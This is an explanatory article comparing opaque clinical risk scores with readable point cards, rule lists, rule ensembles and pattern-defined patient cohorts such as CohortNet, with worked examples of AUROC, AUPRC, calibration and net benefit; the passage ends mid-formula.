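# Patient groups defined by readable patterns as an alternative to opaque risk scores in clinical decision support

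## Risk scores, opaque models and patient groups: what is being compared

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. It includes alerts, reminders, order sets, patient summaries and diagnostic aids, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software in the United States. One common form is the risk score, a number estimating how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, such as death in hospital or sepsis. Many risk scores now come from opaque models, or black boxes, usually deep neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees. A person cannot follow how these models get from patient data to an output. An alternative is to show the clinician groups of earlier patients who share a stated combination of measurements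 with the new patient, and what happened to them.

### One patient, three displays

*CohortNet* (Cai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that combines a neural network with patient groups to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of records. The paper follows an intensive-care patient, called Patient A, who is breathing slowly and getting worse.

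An opaque score would give Patient A's doctor a single number, such as the 47% risk of death that CohortNet's neural network calculated from Patient A's own measurements alone. Because the number comes without reasons, developers often add a second program that draws a bar chart of contributing features. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between the average patient's risk and this patient's risk among the features, with one bar for each. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication subtracts one.

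A point score needs no second program. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents a card of 15 variables, with points that a doctor can add up by hand using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care. A patient aged between 60 and 74 gets 7 points, ventilation adds 9, and a highest blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys clear) between 23 and 64 adds 5. A table converts the total into a risk, with 50 points meaning 12.7% and 67 points meaning 50%. Each variable counts separately, so a lowest respiratory rate between 9.5 and 13 breaths a minute adds 2 points and one between 13 and 17 adds 5, whatever the carbon dioxide level. Slow breathing like Patient A's therefore contributes little to the total.

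The third display is a list of groups. Cai and colleagues report four that Patient A matches:

| Pattern | Earlier patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Low respiratory rate, high blood urea nitrogen, high carbon dioxide | 125 | 36.8% |
| Low respiratory rate, abnormal levels of two liver enzymes | 2,188 | 29.3% |
| Low respiratory rate, high bicarbonate, high carbon dioxide | 1,019 | 16.0% |
| Normal respiratory rate, heart rate and bicarbonate | 12,858 | 12.1% |

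Patient A can belong to both the first and last groups because a patient needs only one matching moment in the 48 hours to qualify. A doctor can check every row against the chart. However, none of the four rates is close to 47%, and CohortNet's estimate rose to 61% once it had combined the matching groups with the patient's own data. The list contributed to that estimate, but nobody could work out 61% from the list alone.

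### The decision a risk number serves

A risk score is useful when it changes what someone does, and that requires a cut-off, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call the decision threshold in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every woman who needed one. Discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

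Predictions of death inform different decisions. The FDA guidance contrasts software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning beforehand, with software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can escalate care at once. Doctors planning a transplant have time to question an estimate, but those responding to an escalation alert have very little and may not get through either a bar chart or a list of groups. A list also doesn't remove the need for a threshold, because Patient A's doctor would still have to decide whether to act on 16.0% in one group and 36.8% in another.

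### What a pattern cohort is

A pattern cohort is a group of patients who all match one explicit combination of feature states. A feature is a measurement, such as respiratory rate, and a feature state is one of a few categories, such as low, normal or high, into which software or a clinician sorts that measurement. Cai and colleagues write a pattern as a set of feature-state pairs, such as {(respiratory rate, low), (carbon dioxide, high), (bicarbonate, high)}. A patient joins the cohort if and only if every pair holds at the same time step. CohortNet finds its patterns through an automated search of past records, without experts writing them down first.

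Epidemiologists use "cohort" differently. In a cohort study, researchers choose people by a characteristic fixed in advance, such as blood pressure above 140/90, and compare their outcomes with those of people who lack it. A pattern cohort comes with a patient count and a death rate. The 36.8% death rate in the table's top row does not show that high urea nitrogen caused any deaths, or that lowering it would help.

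Clustering programs commonly group patients by overall similarity, measured as a distance across all their data. Nobody can state the rule for belonging to such a cluster in one sentence. The standard method, K-means, also puts each patient in exactly one cluster, whereas Patient A matches at least four pattern cohorts.

A cohort is most easily confused with a diagnosis. Slow breathing with high carbon dioxide and high bicarbonate fits respiratory acidosis, in which the lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide and the body raises bicarbonate to compensate. A doctor who makes that diagnosis is making a claim about a cause and will look for it. The pattern consists only of the three readings, and many cohorts correspond to no disease. For example, the 12,858 patients in the bottom row have three normal measurements in common. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some groups that help prediction have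 no clear medical meaning and need review by clinicians.

### Readable models and added explanations

A readable model is one whose whole calculation a clinician can inspect and follow, such as a short rule list or a point score. On Zhu and colleagues' card, the whole calculation is a sum of points and a table that converts the sum into a prediction. A post-hoc explanation describes an opaque model's output and is produced by a separate method after the prediction. Methods that work with any model, such as SHAP, usually alter the inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the relation. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. A bar chart explaining an opaque model may be unfaithful, but the problem hardly arises for a point card because the card shows the calculation itself.

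A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that engineers can in principle describe every operation of even the most complex program. But the description would be too long and involved for a person to understand.

Pattern cohorts can be used in either readable or opaque tools. A tool that displayed only the table above would be readable. CohortNet as a whole is opaque because a neural network turns its readable groups into the final prediction, so the merits of the groups do not necessarily apply to the prediction.

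### Three measures of accuracy, on ten invented patients

Suppose a model gives ten patients the following risks of death, and two of them die.

| Predicted risk | 60% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Two patients who died and eight who survived make 16 pairs. The model orders 15 of them correctly, but in the other it ranks the survivor at 45% above the patient at 35% who died. AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

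AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how well a model finds a rare outcome without many false alarms. When the outcome is death, precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of all deaths that the model flags. A common way to approximate AUPRC is to rank patients from highest to lowest predicted risk and average the precision at each death. If there are two deaths, ranked first and third, the precision is 1 out of 1 at the first death and 2 out of 3 at the second, so the average is 0.83.

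On a ward with the same two deaths but ten times as many survivors as in the table, the model's AUROC would stay at 0.94, because it would still order 150 of 160 pairs correctly. But ten survivors would now rank above the second death, so precision there would fall to 2 out of 12 and AUPRC would drop to 0.58. AUPRC falls because deaths are rarer, even though the model ranks patients just as well, so AUPRC figures from hospitals with different death rates are hard to compare.

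Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The ten risks in the table add up to 2.0 expected deaths, and two patients died. On the second ward, the predicted risks add up to about 11.5 expected deaths, but only two patients died, so the model overstates risk nearly sixfold there. Agreement on the total is the weakest test of calibration. Predictions should also match outcomes at each level of risk, so that about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% die. Analysts check this with a calibration plot.

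Ranking measures do not detect this kind of error. Dividing every risk in the table by ten leaves AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but the expected number of deaths falls to 0.2. The error does harm when doctors use a threshold to decide when to act. A threshold of 25%, for example, means accepting up to three false alarms per true one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*). At 25%, the original risks give a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.17, compared with −0.07 for treating everybody and 0 for treating nobody. After the division by ten, no patient reaches the threshold, so net benefit falls to 0.

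Researchers disagree about AUPRC. Because deaths are rare in their data, Cai and colleagues use it as their primary measure, and Zhu and colleagues report it beside AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues object that it has no clear interpretation and does not directly account for patients the model correctly classifies as low risk. They would report AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks for each outcome. Their objection is strongest when models are compared between hospitals, where death rates can differ. Within one dataset the death rate is the same for every model, so AUPRC can still rank them, but it cannot show that any of them is fit to guide a decision.

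### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude towards a tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The answers depend on the patient the clinician has in mind. In the acute-care survey *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 respondents expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients, and 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care.

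Reliance is how far a tool changes what a clinician decides, which only behaviour can reveal. A common measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the clinician's first estimate and the tool's estimate that the clinician then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is better than the doctor's own judgement and not when it is worse.

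How much people trust a system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that some people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, while others have to rely on a system they distrust. Someone who accepts every recommendation relies heavily on the tool without telling good advice from bad.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists each judge 24 images of skin lesions, see advice that was deliberately wrong on five, and revise their answers if they wished. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to take its advice, whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the advice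 was right, participants switched in 139 of 1,384 cases. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove appropriate reliance, because a doctor who copied the advice every time would have scored 79% without exercising any judgement.

There is less evidence on behaviour than on attitudes. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 reported trust that matched the AI's competence, and in three of those, reliance was sometimes accompanied by over-reliance or bias. In medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments of explanations. The same review includes a study of emergency physicians who saw the AI's predictions and did not change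 their diagnoses.

### The public intensive-care records

Much of the accuracy evidence comes from three public collections of deidentified records. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 critical-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients at the same hospital from 2008 to 2022, according to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the data. Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* page lists 546,028 hospitalizations of 223,452 people in version 3.1. The eICU database is geographically broader. PhysioNet reports that it covers over 200,000 unit stays by more than 139,000 patients in 335 units at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

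The two MIMIC collections come from the same hospital and overlap by several years, so good results on both are weak evidence of good performance elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues used a harder test, training on MIMIC-III and testing on eICU. Cai and colleagues used all three collections but split each one separately into training, validation and test patients.

### Three questions for a hospital team

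A team choosing between these displays first needs to know whether readable models and pattern cohorts are less accurate than opaque models on the same patients. If they are at least as accurate, the case for an opaque model is weak.

If they do lose some, it matters whether a post-hoc explanation can adequately replace a model that people can read. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus even on whether clinical AI must be explainable. One camp prioritizes tested accuracy and notes that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. The other holds that doctors cannot responsibly apply evidence to an individual patient unless they can interpret it.

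The remaining question is whether clinicians accept readable groups and use them well. Patient A's doctor, for example, would give weight to the 125 earlier patients when their history is relevant, and set them aside when a bedside finding shows that Patient A is different.

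## Finding patient groups with rules and subgroup search

Researchers were writing programs that search past records for groups like Patient A's decades before CohortNet. Most of these programs turn measurements into yes-or-no conditions, join the conditions into patterns, score the patterns, remove redundant ones and keep a short set. They differ mainly in what they score and in how they turn the remaining patterns into a prediction for one patient.

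### From measurements to candidate patterns

A condition is a statement that is either true or false of a patient, such as "age 60 or over". Some teams fix the cut-offs before the search. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, split continuous measurements into familiar bands, such as ages 40 to 49 and 50 to 59, or into quarters with equal numbers of patients. Other teams use programs that search for the cut-offs that best separate outcomes. This can fit the data more closely, but it also produces thresholds no doctor would choose, such as a platelet count of 136.7.

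The number of possible patterns grows quickly as conditions are added. Fifteen measurements with three states each (low, normal and high) give 945 patterns of two conditions, 12,285 of three and 110,565 of four. Programs limit the search by setting a maximum number of conditions and a minimum support, which is the number of patients a pattern must cover to be kept. Adding a condition to a pattern never increases the number of patients it covers, so if low respiratory rate with high carbon dioxide covers too few, the program can skip every longer pattern that contains both conditions.

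Letham and colleagues used FP-Growth, a standard algorithm that returns every pattern within these limits. Any other exhaustive algorithm would return the same patterns, so the limits matter far more than the choice of algorithm. A pattern that matches too few patients to reach the minimum support will never be returned, even if all of them died.

### How the score decides which group wins

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die and that the search has produced two patterns.

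| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 50 | 400 |
| Deaths | 15 | 60 |
| Death rate | 30% | 15% |
| Lift (death rate ÷ overall rate of 10%) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of all deaths covered | 15% | 60% |
| Coverage × excess death rate | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

Pattern A ranks higher on death rate and lift, and pattern B ranks higher on the other two scores. Coverage times excess rate is the number of deaths above the number expected at the average rate, divided by the total number of patients. Pattern A has 10 extra deaths, because 15 of its patients died and 5 would have died at the average rate. Pattern B has 20 extra deaths, because 60 died and 40 would have died at the average rate.

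Scores like this drive subgroup discovery, the search for groups whose outcomes differ markedly from everybody else's. Many versions let the user decide how much size should count. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, looks for people who benefit unusually from a treatment, and multiplies a measure of the benefit by coverage raised to a power α. Applied to the death rates above, the score would be:

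score = coverage^α × excess death rate

With α at 0, size doesn't count, and pattern A scores 0.20 to pattern B's 0.05. With α at 1, pattern B scores higher, 0.02 to 0.01. They tie at α = 2/3 because pattern B covers eight times as many patients, pattern A has four times the excess, and 8^(2/3) = 4.

A hospital team can choose between the two patterns by asking what it would do for the patients in the group. Pattern B has the higher net benefit at a decision threshold of 10% (0.022 against 0.011), while pattern A has the higher net benefit at 20% (0.006 against −0.025), with the crossover at about 13%. Coverage times excess rate ranks groups in the same order as net benefit with the threshold set to the average risk, so it is a poor default for a team that would act only on patients at much higher risk than average. Chiu's alternative is to run the search with several values of α and show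 the user a range of groups in which no group beats another on both size and effect.

The exponent on group size strongly affects the results on real data. Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, present SYSURV, a program that scores a group by multiplying two quantities: the distance between its members' estimated survival curves and the population's, and the group's size raised to a power. When tuning the program, they almost always settled on a power of 0.2 or less. Over 13 datasets, SYSURV's groups covered a median of 6.3% of people, compared with 34% to 66% for three rival programs. On heart-attack records from 1,878 patients, their usual range of settings produced a group that had no conditions and contained everybody. A power of 0.025 produced a group of 470 patients defined by three conditions.

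The highest-scoring patterns are often near-copies of one another. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the number of patients who match both patterns divided by the number who match at least one. It equals 1 when two patterns select the same patients. If 420 patients match A or B and 30 of them match both, the similarity is 30/420, or 0.07. SYSURV discourages near-copies by rewarding each new group for differing from the groups already found as well as from the population.

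A doctor can use subgroup discovery to predict a patient's risk of death by finding a group that the patient matches and using that group's death rate. But a patient who matches both groups A and B gets two predictions, 30% and 15%, and a patient who matches neither gets none.

### Ordered rule lists

A rule list removes the ambiguity by ordering the patterns and basing the prediction on the first one a patient matches. Suppose that 10 of the 30 patients who match both patterns died. With A first, the list predicts a risk of 30% for patients who match A, 13.5% for those who match only B, and 6.0% for everyone else. With B first, it predicts 15% for patients who match B, 25% for those who match only A, and 6.0% for everyone else. A patient who matches both therefore has a predicted risk of 30% on one list and 15% on the other, even though both lists come from the same records.

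Letham and colleagues' method, Bayesian Rule Lists, chooses the rules and their order together. It looks for lists with a high posterior probability:

P(list | data) ∝ P(outcomes | list) × P(list)

The first term on the right is large when the rules separate patients with different outcomes. The second term, the prior, favours short lists. The user sets it by stating roughly how many rules to expect and how many conditions in each. The program starts from a random list and repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule. It keeps changes that raise the probability and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre list.

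With two outcomes and Letham and colleagues' settings, a rule's predicted risk is (deaths + 1)/(patients + 2), counting only patients who match that rule and no earlier one. Pattern A at the top of a list would have a predicted risk of 16/52, or 31%. The adjustment changes predictions more for tiny groups. If both of two patients died, the predicted risk is 75% instead of 100%. Their main application was predicting stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. From 12,586 patients and 4,148 candidate factors, the program produced a short list that predicted stroke better than CHADS₂, a point score that doctors already used.

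Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, added the requirement that risk must fall from each rule to the next. The list with B at the top would break it, because 25% follows 15%. Their program uses a similar search, which took 35 seconds on a laptop to produce this list from records of breast masses seen on mammograms:

| Rule | Risk of malignancy | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| If irregular shape and age 60 or over | 85.2% | 230 |
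| Otherwise, if spiculated (spiky) margin and age 45 or over | 78.1% | 64 |
| Otherwise, if ill-defined margin and age 60 or over | 69.2% | 39 |
| Otherwise, if irregular shape | 63.4% | 153 |
| Otherwise, if lobular shape and density 2 or more | 39.7% | 63 |
| Otherwise, if round shape and age 60 or over | 26.1% | 46 |
| Otherwise | 10.4% | 366 |

A woman of 50 whose mass has an irregular shape and a smooth margin matches the fourth rule but not the first three, so her risk is 63.4%. A doctor looking only for the most urgent cases can stop after the first few rules.

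Each row is easy to misread because it applies only to patients not matched by the rows above it. The fourth row's malignancy rate of 63.4% for irregular masses leaves out the older women, whom the first row already covers. Across those two rows, 293 of 383 irregular masses (77%) were malignant. A row in a rule list therefore differs from a pattern cohort, which includes every patient who matches the pattern.

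Wang and Rudin found that the falling order sometimes reduced accuracy, though generally not by much. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen, 2017) later offered a "softly" falling version, which penalises a rise in risk without forbidding it. Chen's search also calculates bounds on how good the best list can be and uses them to discard whole families of lists without testing each one.

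### Rule ensembles

In a rule ensemble, every rule that a patient matches contributes to the prediction. The best-known method is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It grows many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule. It then gives every rule a weight, using a regression called LASSO that minimises:

average prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

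The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so most weights shrink to exactly zero and their rules drop out of the model. A larger λ leaves fewer rules. RuleFit can also include ordinary linear terms, such as a steady rise in risk for each year of age.

To make a prediction, the program adds the weights of the matching rules to a starting value and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the starting value is −2.5, pattern A adds 1.2 and pattern B adds 0.5. A patient who matches both has a total of −0.8, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. A patient who matches only B has a probability of 12%, and one who matches neither has a probability of 8%. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, but no single group's death rate explains it.

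Wu, Huang and Chang (2021), in *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis*, applied RuleFit to 2,021 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They grew 375 trees of at most three levels, which produced 77 rules. They kept the 62 rules that separated patients with different survival and became weaker when any one condition was removed. A regression on those rules had an AUROC of 0.781, slightly below the 0.794 of SAPS-II, an established severity score. RuleFit had apparently found the rules using all 2,021 patients, including those later used for testing, so the 0.781 may be too high.

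Each rule is easy to read on its own, but a patient can match rules that conflict. One rule raises the predicted risk for patients over 46 whose arterial pH is 7.2 or less. Another lowers it for patients who score at least 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and have a heart rate of 129 or less and creatinine of 1.7 or less. A conscious 70-year-old with a pH of 7.1 could match both. Padmanabhan and colleagues consider this kind of conflict the main drawback of RuleFit. Even with all 62 rules, a doctor would need their weights to resolve the conflict and calculate a patient's risk, but Wu and colleagues left the weights out of the paper because they considered the details of the regression trivial.

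Software for building rule ensembles has improved since 2008. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) reports that pre produced more accurate ensembles with fewer terms than the original RuleFit program on four benchmark datasets.

#### Seven rules that select many of the same patients

Each RuleFit rule is a path through a tree, so it includes every condition on that path, even ones that may add little. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *BRP-GABLE*, try to avoid this by keeping each simple rule available after splitting it into longer ones. Their program draws 50 random resamples of the patients and builds up to ten rules from each. A rule may have at most two conditions, and a new split must leave at least 5% of the sample on each side. The program pools the rules, deletes exact duplicates and runs a single LASSO on the rest, together with linear terms.

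Li and colleagues tested it on 1,338 people with a blood-protein abnormality, monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance, that can precede cancer. Of these, 938 died during follow-up. Over 100 random splits of the data, the method ranked patients' survival about as well as RuleFit and used fewer terms, though two opaque tree ensembles had the highest average scores. The final model had a linear term for age and seven rules:

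| Rule | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Age 73 or less, haemoglobin above 11.7 | 0.856 |
| Age 75 or less, creatinine 1.2 or less | 0.914 |
| Age 72 or less, haemoglobin above 11.1 | 0.943 |
| Age 79 or less, haemoglobin above 12.6 | 0.948 |
| Age 78 or less, creatinine 1.7 or less | 0.951 |
| Age 72 or less, haemoglobin above 10.9 | 0.977 |
| Age 72 or less, creatinine 1.5 or less | 0.998 |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients who match the rule die at a lower rate, if everything else in the model is equal. A 70-year-old with haemoglobin of 12 and creatinine of 1.0 matches every rule except the fourth. Multiplying the six ratios gives 0.68, so the model estimates that this patient's death rate is about a third lower than that of a 70-year-old who matches none of the rules. Calculating the patient's probability of surviving five years would also require the model's baseline survival curve.

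The third and sixth rules differ only in whether the haemoglobin cut-off is 11.1 or 10.9, and they select almost the same people, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.99. Across all pairs, the similarity ranges from 0.55 to 0.99. The program kept such rules because it deletes only exact duplicates. Each rule also covers between 44.5% and 67.3% of the patients, so none picks out an unusual group. Together, the rules approximate in steps a gradual rise in risk as age and creatinine go up and haemoglobin goes down. That is a good way to predict survival, but a doctor who saw six matching groups on a screen could easily take them for six separate pieces of evidence. A team that wants to display the rules should first merge those that overlap heavily.

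### Using a neural network to guide the search

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to suggest which measurements belong together. The network compresses each patient's record into a list of between 16 and 128 numbers, called an embedding. A decision tree then finds rules in those numbers, such as "the fifth is above 0.44 and the eleventh is −0.21 or less". Such a rule means nothing to a doctor, so the program translates it. It identifies the five original measurements that most influence the numbers in the rule, then fits a second tree of at most two levels to select roughly the same patients. In one diabetes dataset, the translation was glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8.

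The team compared 80 translated rules with rules that a decision tree had found directly in the raw measurements. The translated rules' AUROC was higher by 0.14 on average. It was higher on five of the six datasets, by between 0.04 for heart disease and 0.23 for a large diabetes survey. The exception was adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare metabolic disease, where the raw rules had an AUROC of 0.986 and the translated rules 0.862. The abstract names heart disease as the exception, but the translated rules did slightly better there. One of the six datasets covers income in a census and has no clinical outcome.

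The improvement may not have come from the neural network. The AUROC here is the average of a single rule's sensitivity and specificity, which ranks groups exactly as coverage times excess rate does. In the worked example it would be 0.56 for pattern A and 0.61 for pattern B. The raw rules came from trees that could grow much deeper than two levels, and a rule at the end of a long path often covers too few patients to do well on this measure. The translated rules also scored higher than the embedding rules they were meant to approximate in 67 of 80 cases, which is odd if the embedding caused the improvement. A fairer test would compare the translated rules with the best two-condition rules from a direct search of the raw measurements. The researchers also used only one random split of each dataset and ran no formal statistical test.

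Readability at least makes some mistakes visible. One published rule predicts heart disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, a change on the electrocardiogram during exercise, is 1.4 or less. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, more ST depression and a lower maximum heart rate usually point towards disease, so the labels may have been swapped. A cardiologist could spot this problem in seconds, but could not have spotted it in the embedding rule.

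### When a rule stops being readable

Al Rahwanji and colleagues describe SYSURV's rules as human-readable, and on ordinary data many of them are, with a median length of three conditions over the 13 datasets. They also ran SYSURV on two cohorts of people with head and neck cancer, using the activity of 158 genes. In the first cohort, of 136 patients, one rule has 28 conditions and covers 6 people, and another has 33 conditions and covers 12. Each condition gives a range for one gene, so a doctor would have to check 28 ranges to tell whether a new patient belonged to the group of six.

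These rules came from SYSURV, not from the three rival programs in the same paper. SYSURV does not shorten its rules by default, so that users can see every gene that might be relevant and choose among them. That is reasonable for a laboratory looking for ideas, but much less so for a bedside tool.

Long rules can isolate a handful of people even when no single condition is very selective. If 90% of patients met each of 28 independent conditions, only about 5% would meet them all, or about 7 of 136. Real gene measurements are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. The survival differences in this cohort were not statistically significant.

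SYSURV can optionally prune a rule by repeatedly removing the condition whose loss changes the group's membership least, stopping before the Jaccard similarity with the original group drops below 0.95. In the second cancer cohort, pruning cut a rule of about 30 conditions to 7, and the rule still selected 12 patients. In the first, it cut the 33-condition rule only to 28. Pruning preserves membership only among the patients already in the data, so the long and short versions may select different people at another hospital.

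Most of the other methods limit rule length from the start. Li and colleagues allow two conditions per rule, and Wu and colleagues allow three. The designers chose these limits by judgement rather than by measuring what clinicians can follow. Limiting the length of each rule is also not enough when a model has many rules. The mammography list has 11 conditions in total, and a doctor can often stop partway down, whereas Wu and colleagues' model requires checking all 62 rules before adding up the weights. Chiu therefore caps both the length of each rule and the total number of conditions in the set.

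## Combining patient groups with a neural network: how CohortNet works

The rule searches described so far mostly start from one value per measurement, such as a patient's age or a single creatinine result. Two days in intensive care produce a long series of readings for each measurement, and the direction of change can matter as much as any one value. CohortNet, the system behind Patient A's four groups, uses a neural network to summarise each series and then looks for patterns in the summaries. It also uses the resulting groups in its prediction, so they change the risk score a doctor sees.

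### Earlier systems that grouped whole patients

Other researchers had already tried to improve neural networks with information from similar patients. In GRASP, published in 2021, a network calculates a vector, or list of numbers, for each patient. GRASP sorts these vectors into clusters with K-Means, one small batch of patients at a time, and adds information from similar clusters to each patient's own vector. PPN clusters all patients' vectors at once, picks the real patients closest to the cluster centres as typical cases, and compares each new patient with them.

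Like other clustering methods, both systems group patients without giving a rule for membership. Cai and colleagues also object that groups drawn from a small batch offer too little evidence to convince clinicians. CohortNet instead clusters the readings of each measurement separately and builds patient groups from combinations of those clusters.

### One channel for each measurement

CohortNet starts from a grid for each patient that has a row for each measurement and a column for each time step in the first 48 hours. In MIMIC-III, the grid has 63 rows, covering vital signs and laboratory tests. Each row has its own channel in the network.

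At every time step, a channel produces three vectors, one for the reading, one for its interactions with other measurements and one for its trend. The reading's vector is a blend of two learned vectors, weighted by where the reading lies between a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds were 0 and 40 breaths a minute, a rate of 10 would take a quarter of one vector and three quarters of the other. The interaction vector depends on attention scores, which set how much weight the network gives each of the other 62 measurements. The trend vector comes from a gated recurrent unit, a small network that processes a series in order and keeps a running summary.

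Another layer merges these into a single vector for that measurement at that moment. Two patients who both breathe 12 times a minute can therefore have quite different vectors, perhaps because one patient's breathing has been slowing for six hours or because their carbon dioxide levels differ.

A second recurrent unit in each channel summarises the merged vectors over the 48 hours, and CohortNet joins the 63 summaries into one vector for the patient. This vector is the part of the model that people cannot interpret, but it is enough to predict death without any patient groups.

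### Sorting readings into states

To find the states of respiratory rate, CohortNet gathers the merged vectors for that measurement from every training patient at every time step, which gives roughly 800,000 vectors with hourly steps and about 16,900 training admissions. K-Means places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each resulting cluster is a state. A new reading gets the state of the centre nearest its vector, and a measurement that never appears in a patient's record gets a separate state.

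Cai and colleagues tried between three and nine states for each measurement, and seven gave the highest AUPRC on MIMIC-III. They also tried two other clustering methods. Co-clustering was slower and less accurate, and hierarchical clustering ran out of memory.

The state numbers have no order. For example, S7 means a high reading for carbon dioxide but a normal one for heart rate. Labels such as "low" and "high" are assigned afterwards, based on the average reading in each state.

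### Choosing three measurements out of 63

If each of 63 measurements can be in one of seven states, there are 7^63, or about 10^53, full combinations. Almost every patient would have a unique one, and a death rate based on one patient is not useful. Patterns of three measurements are far fewer, because there are 39,711 ways to choose three measurements from 63 and each choice has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of states, making 13.6 million patterns.

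CohortNet narrows the search further by reusing the attention scores. For each measurement at each time step, it keeps the two others with the highest scores and records the current states of all three as a pattern. For Patient A's respiratory rate, the measurements with high scores included blood urea nitrogen, carbon dioxide and peak inspiratory pressure, the highest pressure in the airway during a breath. Each patient yields at most 63 patterns per time step, one for each measurement, instead of 39,711. CohortNet then removes patterns that are too rare in the training data.

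The number of partners is adjustable, and two worked best. Using fewer partners or states produces broad cohorts with many patients and little detail, while using more of either produces narrow cohorts that can overfit by capturing chance patterns in the training data.

Cai and colleagues compare this use of attention to the way a clinician reads an abnormal result alongside a few related ones. However, an attention score only measures how heavily the network draws on one measurement when it processes another, so a pair can have a high score even if patients with that combination die at the average rate. Subgroup discovery scores a pattern directly by the outcomes of the patients who match it. In CohortNet, outcomes affect the choice of partners only through training, which adjusts the attention scores to improve the final prediction.

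The contribution of attention is also unclear. Pattern-mining software can search 13.6 million patterns directly, especially if each pattern must cover a minimum number of patients. Cai and colleagues did not compare their shortcut with an exhaustive search or with picking two partners at random.

### From matching patients to a prediction

For each pattern that passes the filter, CohortNet retrieves the training patients who matched it at any time step. A patient who matched only in hour 2 and then recovered counts the same as one who matched in hour 47.

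CohortNet describes each cohort with a two-part vector. The first part is the average of the members' own vectors for the measurement in question. The second records their outcomes and characteristics, including the death rate and the mix of demographic groups. The formula does not exclude patients from their own cohorts during training, so a patient's outcome is used to help predict itself. One death changes the rate by less than a percentage point in a cohort of 125, but by ten points in a cohort of ten. Very small cohorts could therefore look more informative in training than they are for new patients.

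When a new patient arrives, CohortNet finds the matching cohorts and uses a second set of attention scores to weight them. These weights depend on how the patient's latest vector for a measurement compares with each cohort's vector, and they add up to 1 for each measurement. The final prediction is:

predicted risk = σ(w_p · h + b + w_c · g)

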